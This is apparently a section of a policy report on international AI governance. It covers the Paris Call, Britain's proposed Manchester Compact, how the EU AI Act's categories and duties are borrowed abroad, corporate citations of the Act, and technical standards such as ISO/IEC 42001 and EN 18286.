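| Serious incidents | Everyone is committed to sharing information, reporting and early warning systems | On the details, they only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements and of exploring a cooperation mechanism |
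| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | For concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

The third row matters most for the spread of requirements. A developer promises to obey whatever safety standards its own authorities have set, so the promise requires nothing of a developer in a country that has set none. The promise to have a shutdown mechanism is the firmest because an inspector could check whether the mechanism exists and works, but the Call does not provide for inspections.

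*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. The French campaign group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk and no penalty for a signatory that breaks its commitments.

Many more countries signed a narrower French declaration that week on protecting children from unsafe AI. Dozens joined, including the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Both texts were declarations signed in the same city in the same week, so the gap in numbers probably has more to do with the subject. Few governments want to be seen refusing to protect children, and few have an AI industry that would bear the cost.

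Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November its Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the country's G20 presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
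- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

No country has signed anything yet. The first guardrail is close to the OECD adherents' May 2024 agreement that people should be able to override a harmful system. The second develops the OECD's principles on transparency and accountability. The third is new, since the OECD text does not include checks of developers' work by outside experts.

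Choosing the G20 is ambitious because both the United States and China belong to it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), in which the Greek news site Enikos summarises a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

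Britain is also trying to export requirements that it has not enacted. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home. On privacy, by contrast, the EU already had a working law to offer other countries, and it made data transfers easier for those that matched it. Britain can offer the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. This may well attract countries with few specialists of their own, but it gives Britain little leverage over the two countries that build most of the leading models.

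*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, hoping that President Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make agreement easier. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board.

### Whether agreed words lead to law

Supporters of such texts argue that they give governments a shared vocabulary for later laws. The OECD's 2024 review concluded that the Recommendation is a useful reference for national policymaking, though the OECD is not a neutral judge of its own work. The spread of its definition of an AI system is better evidence. Legislators in Brussels, Seoul and Sacramento started from nearly the same sentence, so a company can at least expect their laws to cover roughly the same systems. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines were not binding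 either, and most of the African privacy laws that Cottier and Greenleaf compared contain the principles of that period.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) proposes that governments prepare treaty frameworks in advance, including agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks, so that they can act quickly after an AI crisis. This preparation is sensible, but the history of laws against terrorist financing suggests that a ready text is not enough. Most governments passed strong laws only after the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began listing countries with weak controls.

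The main counterargument is that agreement on a word can hide disagreement about its meaning. American and German accountants, who have similar training, differed by a few percentage points in how they interpreted "probable". Nobody has run the same test on "unreasonable" safety risks or on humans being able to "step in", but officials in Washington and Beijing would probably differ more. A government that has signed a declaration can also cite it when others ask for a firmer commitment. Golpayegani and colleagues compared 13 documents from the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe, and concluded that it is time to move beyond high-level principles.

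Both arguments have some support. The shared text has spread wording, particularly one definition, but there is much less evidence that it has spread duties, which governments have mostly taken from their own existing law or from the EU. Vagueness helped the principles spread, but it may be becoming less effective. A change of leader does not explain why the United States stayed out of the Paris Call, because Donald Trump was President both then and when the G20 welcomed the AI principles in 2019. Signing the later text meant agreeing to more, and by then far more money and power were at stake. Britain faces the same choice between vague and specific terms with its Compact. It could keep the guardrails loose enough for Washington and Beijing to sign, or it could attach the international standards that the AI Security Institute has promised to publish before the G20 meets in Miami, and risk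 objections from one or both.

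## The EU AI Act outside Europe

The Paris Call asks developers to follow whatever safety standards their own authorities have set, and the EU has set many. Its AI Act, a binding law of 113 articles that entered into force in August 2024, also covers foreign companies that sell in Europe. Many people in Brussels expected the Act to spread as the GDPR had. Several countries have since borrowed its categories, but few have borrowed its duties, and the evidence of its influence on companies is weaker than headlines suggest.

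### A precise list of uses and a vague set of duties

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk that their use creates. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide, gives four levels.

| Level of risk | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools | Banned |
| High | CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery | Allowed if the system meets a set of requirements |
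| Limited | Chatbots, AI-generated images | Companies must tell people that AI is involved |
| Minimal or none | Most other systems, such as AI in video games | No new duties |

Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because it serves one of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, in fields such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration.

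Suppose an American company sells CV-sorting software to a German employer. The software is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act exempts listed systems that do only minor preparatory work, but not if they profile people, as CV-sorting software does. Once the duties apply, the company will have to manage risks throughout the software's life, train it on suitable data, write technical documentation, and design it to log its activity and allow human oversight. The company will also have to check for itself that it meets these requirements, sign a declaration that it does, register the software in an EU database and report serious incidents. The employer will have duties too, such as telling applicants that it uses the software.

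The Act's list of high-risk uses is a detailed rule because it settles in advance which systems carry duties, but the duties themselves are mostly principles. Training data must be "relevant" and "sufficiently representative" and accuracy must be "appropriate", with no figure given for either. The Act leaves the specifics to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant, and most of them are late. A legislature that copies the Act therefore adopts a precise list of uses with rather vague requirements for them.

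During the negotiations, the EU added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for severe risks and reduce them.

The Act binds any provider whose models or systems reach users in the EU. The highest fines, for banned practices, are €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. American firms are the leading suppliers of AI models and systems, so they bear much of the cost. Nagrath (2026) complains of this in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the think tank ITIF.

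The Act can also apply when only a system's output reaches Europe. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, give the example of a European lender relying on a credit score calculated by a firm in Lagos. They add that African firms outside the Act's legal reach may still face its requirements in contracts, because European customers need evidence about testing and human oversight from their suppliers.

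### The postponed timetable

In May 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because companies would otherwise have had to meet the high-risk requirements without the standards that explain them. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary.

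| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for generators already on sale before August |
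| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Before the amendment, high-risk duties were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to most regulated products a year later. The change has been hard to follow from outside Europe. Okoro and Radeljić's guide for African banks and technology firms, for example, still gives August 2026 as the start of important high-risk duties.

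Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), written while the delay was only a proposal, argued that announcing a far-reaching law and then postponing it would damage the EU's credibility and let other jurisdictions move ahead with alternatives. This is plausible, but the delay cannot fully explain the Act's limited influence because, as the European think tank ECDPM points out, countries such as India, Brazil and Japan were developing their own digital rules long before the Omnibus.

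### What other legislatures borrowed

Whether the Act applies in a foreign country does not depend on whether that country's law resembles it. In Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf therefore separates the Act's direct application abroad from its emulation by other legislatures, and gives Chile as an example of emulation. The extent of borrowing varies among five other countries.

| Country | Position | Shared with the EU Act | Left out | Left to later rules |
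|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | A list of sensitive uses, and labels on AI-generated content | Bans, and compulsory assessment before sale | Further uses to add to the list, and how to judge doubtful cases |
| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | Risk levels and many of the bans | Most of the detailed requirements for high-risk systems | How to classify and run systems |
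| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Risk levels, and checks on high-risk systems | A separate level for unacceptable risk | The official list of high-risk systems |
| Brazil | Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies still had it in mid-2026 | Bans, a high-risk list, impact assessments and fines based on turnover | Social media recommendation algorithms, which an earlier draft listed as high-risk | Additions to the high-risk list |
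| Japan | Fully in force since September 2025 | Very little | Risk levels, bans and fines | A national plan and voluntary guidelines |

Legislators mostly adopted the Act's lists, as they had with the GDPR's lawful bases for using data. Other countries also adopted the bans, even Kazakhstan, whose politics are very different from the EU's. Its law forbids social scoring and manipulating people through techniques they cannot perceive. It also restricts emotion recognition, but allows it with the person's consent. The EU bans emotion recognition at work and in schools even with consent, because an employee or pupil can rarely refuse.

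Vietnam moved the bans out of the risk levels and into a list of prohibited acts. Like the EU's list, Vietnam's protects vulnerable groups, but it also forbids using AI to create fake content that seriously threatens national security or public order. China adapted European privacy law in a similar way.

*Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Coringrato, July 2025) found that the language of risk was spreading but that risk tiers remained largely European. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have since adopted tiers. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found only Canada and Brazil drafting frameworks similar to the EU's, a count that omits Vietnam and Kazakhstan. It also reports doubts about Peru, which has two AI laws that resemble the European one but too little oversight to enforce them.

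South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam all brought their AI laws into force in early 2026, well over a year before the EU's own high-risk duties begin. The European categories were still untested, so these countries cannot have copied them because they had worked. More likely, they were imitating a respected regulator and found it convenient to use a ready-made structure.

### Why they left out the rest

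South Korea's AI Basic Act mostly promotes the AI industry, and its sponsors wanted the country to rank among the world's top three AI powers. Suppliers of "high-impact" systems, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage risks, explain results where they can and keep a person in charge. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. 심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, presented this preference for guidance over punishment as a reference for other countries. The law regulates AWS, so one would expect the company to favor this approach.

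Adopting a list also brought the problem of deciding what it covers. In July, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported that Korean industry was still asking how to tell whether a system was high-impact, six months after the law took effect. The question was still open in November. According to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was unclear who had which duties, and that the law lacked adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reported that the government's AI strategy committee decided that month to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before passing new ones, except in defence and security, which the Act does not cover.

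Japan's government gave the clearest reasons for rejecting the European approach. It thought Japan was already behind in developing and using AI, strict rules would slow it further, and existing laws could deal with most harms. Japan's AI act tells companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate misuse and give advice, but not impose fines. Japan had accepted binding privacy rules so that data could move freely from Europe, but it had nothing similar to gain from binding rules on AI.

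The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decision, which is probably the most important difference between the two laws as models for other countries. A Korean company that sells a high-risk system in Germany must meet the European requirements whatever Korean law demands, so copying the Act more faithfully would not give Korean companies easier access to the German market. Without that incentive, legislators outside Europe have taken the parts that suited them.

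Kazakhstan and Vietnam combined risk categories borrowed from the EU with plans for industrial growth. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, wants to fully digitize the country within a few years and created an AI ministry shortly before signing its AI law. Vietnam's government said its law would manage risk while building a domestic industry, and the law sets up a national fund for AI development. In both countries, ministers will decide much of what the risk levels mean, which suits governments that prefer to keep control of the details.

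Brazil's Senate came closest to the European model. Its bill bans some uses outright, gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation and to human review, and sets fines of up to 50 million reais or 2 per cent of turnover. The high-risk list originally included the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, but the rapporteur removed them after opposition senators objected, fearing censorship. The rest of the list was much less controversial. When a bill lists the uses it covers, opponents can get one removed without defeating the whole bill.

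Canada shows what can happen when a bill does not list the systems it covers. The government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, and Coringrato describes it as drawing directly on the EU's approach. It put strict duties on "high-impact" systems but left the meaning of that term to later regulations. Critics complained that nobody could tell whom the law would cover, and in late 2023 the minister responsible proposed a set of classes of high-impact systems. The bill was still in committee when the prorogation of Parliament ended it in January 2025. The change of prime minister that followed explains the timing, but the next government chose not to revive the bill. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada would avoid "over-indexing on warnings and regulation".

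*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the Act's influence abroad is better described as experimentalist governance than as the Brussels Effect. Under experimentalist governance, jurisdictions agree on broad aims, each tries its own means, and they revise their rules after comparing results. The laws of 2026 fit the first two steps fairly well, but there have been few results to compare so far because South Korea held back its fines in the first year and the EU has postponed its strictest duties.

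### Duties on the companies that build the models

Few of these laws place much of a burden on the developers of general-purpose models, most of whom are American or Chinese. The best evidence comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers the EU and 19 countries with no frontier developer, including South Korea, Japan, Brazil, Canada and South Africa. It reviews each jurisdiction's laws, bills, guidance and strategies for provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents, and records where there are none.

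Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and precise definitions tended to appear in guidance and strategies, where they have the least effect. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study required a developer to evaluate its model. The binding duties fell on companies that use or sell applications, mostly because existing regulators already supervised them.

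Schwab and colleagues conclude that these jurisdictions have converged on the form of regulation but not on its force. This matches the results of the FATF's evaluations and the privacy surveys, except that most of these jurisdictions have put the requirement in a non-binding document rather than passing a law and failing to enforce it.

Capacity and leverage probably explain this better than values do. A government in Nairobi or Santiago can inspect a local bank that uses an American model, but it cannot license or tax the company that built it. Kenya and Nigeria are nevertheless drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in the sample, so countries with small AI industries can still propose strict rules. A small industry may even make this easier, since no local developer will lobby against the bill.

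### Five conditions for companies to carry the rules abroad

Companies might still spread the Act by following it everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when they would do so, two years before the EU adopted the law. Building on Bradford's theory, they gave five conditions that make it likely:

- The European market is large, and multinational companies serve much of it.
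- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise a company that follows its home rules already complies.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes a product dearer or slightly worse.
- Keeping a separate version for Europe costs more than selling the European version elsewhere.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 best supports the condition on market size. American companies dominate the European market for AI models and have not left it, though there have been partial withdrawals. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, barred people and companies based in the EU from building with the models directly, though Europeans could use products that others had built on them. But European privacy law seems to have concerned Meta at least as much as the AI Act did.

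Strictness is harder to judge. On paper the Act is stricter than most rules elsewhere, but its heaviest duties will not apply until December 2027, and companies have little reason to pay for compliance worldwide before they have to comply in Europe.

Doubts about the EU's capacity to enforce the Act are also easing only slowly, partly because the standards are late. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and had not taken action against any company by the end of that month, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). The office could, however, demand information and access to models. In November Uuk reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so the powers are having some practical effect.

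Nobody seems to have measured how European customers respond when compliance makes AI more expensive or worse. Europe's dependence on American technology suggests they would keep buying, because they have few alternatives. Funcas observes that the same dependence makes EU policymakers nervous about enforcing strict rules. Dependence therefore makes one of the conditions more likely to hold and another less likely.

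Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effects among high-risk products, which they estimated at 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They thought effects were likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal technology, but less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. These predictions cannot be tested yet because the duties on high-risk products have not begun.

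They were less confident about labels on AI-generated content, which they gave a modest chance of spreading, and about what they called foundation models, which the Commission's original proposal did not single out. The Act's duties have begun in these areas, and companies have made some changes. Axios reports that Anthropic will add watermarks to text from future Claude models to comply with the Act, and that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data. Google and Meta said in July that they would adopt or develop tools for transparency and watermarking. One compliance adviser told Axios that the notices the Act requires had already spread. These examples show that the Act changes what large companies do for Europe. Finding out whether their customers elsewhere get the same treatment would require comparing the same products inside and outside Europe.

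### Companies that cite the Act

The most quoted evidence of a Brussels Effect for AI comes from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which studied what almost 3,000 companies disclose about their use of AI. Press coverage emphasised that 47 per cent of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* gives the underlying percentages, and the figure looks smaller when they are converted into numbers of companies.

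| Group of companies | Share of the group above | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the data | | 2,973 |
| Have a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Refer to the EU AI Act | 53% | 205 |
| Have their headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |

Fewer than a hundred companies outside the EU, about 3 per cent of the sample, therefore cite the Act. Roughly 34 of them, or 35 per cent, are American. The foundation concluded that the effect was "not yet broad-based" and was strongest where companies have the most to gain commercially.

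Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but being based outside the EU does not exempt them. A Californian software company that sells to European customers, for example, falls within the Act's scope. Many of the citing firms are probably in this position, since technology companies account for nearly 40 per cent of them. Others come from neighbours such as Britain, Switzerland and Norway, which trade heavily with the EU. These companies may be citing the Act simply because it applies to them. A Brussels Effect in Bradford's *de facto* sense would require them to follow the Act's rules for customers outside the EU too, which the data do not cover.

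Citing a law is also weak evidence of following it. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* explains that the data come from public disclosures and companies' survey answers. A company can mention the Act to reassure investors, or because its lawyers list every law that might affect the business. Across the whole sample, Thomson Reuters reports, 72 per cent of companies conduct no AI impact assessments. Hajdari adds that only 12.4 per cent have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how the review should happen. Companies that cite the Act do better on plans and board oversight, but larger and better-run companies are likely to do both anyway. An opinion article in the Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, accepts the data as a sign of influence but warns that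 this is not the same as impact.

Counting citations of laws can also miss influence. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 74 versions of privacy policies, along with related documents, from 11 AI model providers in five countries, including OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. It sorted 3,463 changes to individual sentences by subject and compared them with a timeline of events. New products and regulators' actions were the main causes of change, although companies often took some time to respond to regulators. Some companies also replaced the names of particular laws with broader phrases. These companies would disappear from a citation count even if they handled people's data exactly as before.

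The study provides little evidence about the AI Act itself, because it ends in August 2025, the month in which the duties on general-purpose models began, and because privacy policies are mostly governed by privacy law. It does show that OpenAI publishes a separate privacy policy for Europe. A company can evidently meet a legal duty about documents in one region and write something different for everyone else.

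### Whether compliance can stop at the border

Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, makes a general argument against an AI Brussels Effect in an April 2026 article, which Schwab and colleagues summarise. He argues that the GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, after which it made little sense to run a weaker system elsewhere. In his view, AI developers can instead sell the same model everywhere and vary only the risk assessments and disclosures. Building the model is the expensive part, and preparing two sets of paperwork adds little to the cost.

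As an example with invented figures, suppose that a company has prepared full European documentation. Giving it to customers everywhere would cost another 3 million in legal work and lost secrets, while keeping a shorter set for other countries would cost 100,000, so the company will keep two sets. Now suppose that European law requires a change in how the company trains its model. Training and maintaining a second model without the change would cost 50 million, while selling the changed model everywhere would lose 1 million in sales. The company will therefore sell only the changed model, and customers in every country where it does business will get a model that meets the European requirement.

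M. V. Iradukunda had made the opposing case in October 2025, in an article for the ILINA Program, an African AI safety group. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, apply to the model rather than the products built on it. On this argument, the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it, because adapting a model for each market is expensive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thought the Code's safety chapter might influence expectations for advanced AI around the world.

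The two positions are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models. He accepts that the EU could influence practice for these models if it specifies its requirements early enough and they eventually force changes to the model itself. The disagreement is about whether the current requirements meet these conditions, which varies by duty.

| Duty | What the company changes | Can it limit the change to Europe? |
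|---|---|---|
| Documents for regulators and customers | Paperwork | Yes, cheaply |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | The product's interface | Yes, according to the user's location |
| Watermarking text | How the system generates text | Probably, but people copy text across borders |
| Blocking dangerous requests with a separate filter | Software around the model | Yes |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | The model | Only by keeping a second model |
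| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | What the company knows about the model | No, if it sells the same model everywhere |

Iradukunda's argument is strongest for testing. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model while testing it to comply with European law knows about that ability wherever it sells the model. The argument is weaker for safeguards, because companies often use filters, which they can switch on for some customers and off for others. A principle such as "reduce severe risks" lets the developer choose the safeguard, including one that protects only Europeans. A detailed rule about training would be more likely to protect everyone, but it could commit developers to a method that soon becomes outdated.

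Safety paperwork may spread abroad more easily than Christoph's April argument allows, if governments agree on its format. Christoph (2026) made this point himself two months earlier in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*. He notes that a developer preparing its first safety report under the Code could write it only for Europe or in a form that regulators elsewhere can also use. He recommends a standard summary stating which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, which methods they used and which dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evidence was good enough without repeating the tests. He argues that if one such package costs less than a separate one for each country, companies will adopt it even if no foreign legislature copies the Act.

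Christoph expects reliance on European safety tests to work best in countries that import AI, since those hoping to build their own industry may want their own tests even at a higher cost. It also depends on access to the test reports. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to send full safety reports to the AI Office, but not to other governments. Kenya might therefore get a model that its developer has tested to European requirements, while Kenyan officials would have no right to see the results.

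## Technical standards for AI: international, European and Chinese

The common test summary that Christoph proposes would be a technical standard, a document from a standards body that sets out specifications or procedures. Standards can spread detailed specifications from one country to another without a parliament voting on them. Most are voluntary, but a law can refer to them, customers can require them in contracts, and world trade law pushes governments to use them. ISO, the main international standards body, has published a standard on how organisations manage AI. European bodies are writing standards to explain the AI Act, and China has a standard that includes a numerical test for chatbots.

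### Who writes standards and who checks them

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, write AI standards through a joint committee. Their members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, which send experts and vote on drafts. A national body can then issue the finished text as its own standard.

Certification firms, not ISO, issue the certificates. A company pays one of these firms to read its documents, check whether staff follow them and return every year. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The certifier Bureau Veritas, in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, says that Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, assessed its auditors' qualifications and procedures for AI audits. In July 2025 ISO (2025) published extra requirements for firms that audit the management of AI. The system lets a buyer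 in Brazil put some trust in a supplier in South Korea without either government taking part. Its obvious weakness is that the audited company pays the auditor.

### The WTO rule

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds all WTO members, including the United States, China and the EU. Under Article 2.4, a government that writes a compulsory technical rule for products must base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a rule serves an aim such as safety and follows the international standard, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although another country can try to show otherwise.

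Peru used Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade against the EU in a dispute over sardines. A binding EU regulation reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, while a voluntary international food standard let sellers use the name for related species if the label added, for example, the country of origin. In 2002 the WTO's judges ruled against the EU because it had not based its regulation on the standard.

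The rule has less force for AI. The agreement covers goods, so it applies to a medical scanner with AI inside, but many AI companies sell online services, which fall under a different treaty with looser requirements. A government with unusual values can also argue that a standard is inappropriate because it leaves out something the government wants to protect. And the WTO's appeal body has lacked judges since the end of 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing.

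The effect also depends on what the international standard contains. A government that bases its law on a standard without limits or thresholds commits itself to little.

### ISO/IEC 42001: a procedure without a limit

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The Estonian standards body EVS, in *ISO/IEC 42001*, describes it as the first international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control some part of its work. According to *ISO 42001 explained*, by the certifier DQS, the standard has the ten-clause structure of ISO's other management standards, plus an annex of AI-specific controls.

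An organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It then sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses its AI systems against them and considers the effects on individuals and society. It chooses controls, compares them with the annex and gives reasons for any it leaves out. It then carries out internal audits and management reviews and corrects the faults they find.

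Suppose two companies sell software that sorts job applications. One will not release a version that rejects women at a rate more than 2 percentage points above the rate for men, while the other accepts a gap of 15 points. Both write down their limit, measure the gap and act when a version exceeds it. An auditor could certify both if neither breaks the law. A customer can learn from the certificate that the company has a limit and a routine for keeping to it, but not what the limit is. The standard therefore sets detailed requirements for procedure and almost none for results, much like a duty to carry out a privacy impact assessment.

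This makes ISO/IEC 42001 easy to adopt in countries that disagree about what AI should be allowed to do. China issued a national version with the same content, GB/T 45081, in 2024. A catalogue entry for another standard, BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), lists ISO/IEC 42001 with the prefix "BS EN", which means it is both a European and a British standard.

Figures on the use of ISO/IEC 42001 are hard to find. ISO's annual survey counts certificates, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 16 standards whose results appear in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). In that survey, organisations held 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, on quality management, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. Some individual ISO/IEC 42001 certifications are known, including some far from Europe. Bureau Veritas' *ISO 42001:2023* reports that the firm's Dubai office certified the Dubai Police. The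 certificate covers how the force manages its AI, and a European regulator might still object to what the force does with it.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not meet that duty. Accepting the certificate would have saved companies effort. The European Commission explained in February 2026 that it had assessed the standard and found it unsuitable, because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently and their management systems have different aims. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice usually means uncertainty about the organisation's own objectives, so a possible lawsuit counts as a risk to a company even if nobody has been hurt. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

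### How European law leaves the method to standards

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. For the AI Act, the Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them, and Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. The Commission then checks each finished text against the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the text in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law only after this citation. A company may use another method, but then it has to persuade the authorities itself that it complies.

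A standard can explain the Act's demand for "appropriate" accuracy, for instance, by specifying what to measure and on what data. In Kaplow's terms, the legislature saves effort by writing a principle, and a committee later does the work of writing the rule. This arrangement has long been used for products such as toys and lifts, where the harm is mostly physical injury and engineers have decades of accident data.

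Europe has one harmonised standard for AI so far, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission had cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it one of the first building blocks; others to follow include standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Europe has thus finished the part closest to ISO/IEC 42001, on how a company organises itself, but not the parts that would have to specify how to test a system.

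European standards also spread outside the EU without foreign legislation. The members of CEN and CENELEC include bodies from non-EU countries such as Britain, Switzerland, Serbia and Turkey, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of EN 18286, notes that internal rules on giving a European standard national status bind all members. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition of the standard on 23 July 2026, almost three months before the standard had legal effect in the EU. Britain has no AI Act, so the standard is voluntary there and mainly useful to exporters.

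### Why the European standards are late

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The Commission first formally requested standards in May 2023, with a deadline in April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives several reasons for the delay. The standards are complex, and the standards bodies have limited resources. JTC 21 is one of the largest and most varied European committees in memory, and it works by consensus. The Act also contains requirements that existing international standards do not cover, so the committee could not simply adopt ISO texts.

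In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave six delayed drafts to a small drafting group, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They also allowed a standard to skip the final vote if the earlier consultation of national members went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes these measures as exceptional and temporary. If the vote is skipped, comments from the consultation have to wait for the standard's next version. This is a real drawback, because private committees are not elected and rely mainly on broad agreement for their legitimacy.

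Leaving the details to a committee made the EU's law quicker to pass, but someone still had to do the laborious work of developing a method for deciding what counts as "appropriate". In the meantime, the EU had to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems.

### Whether engineers should settle questions of rights

The AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as physical safety, and a technical method can decide a question about rights without appearing to. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Software that selects all the qualified applicants and no one else will select 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. Software that selects 40 per cent of each group will reject at least 10 qualified men and accept at least 10 unqualified women. The first version would meet a standard that requires equal error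 rates, and the second would meet one that requires equal selection rates. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about which is fairer, and better engineering will not resolve that disagreement.

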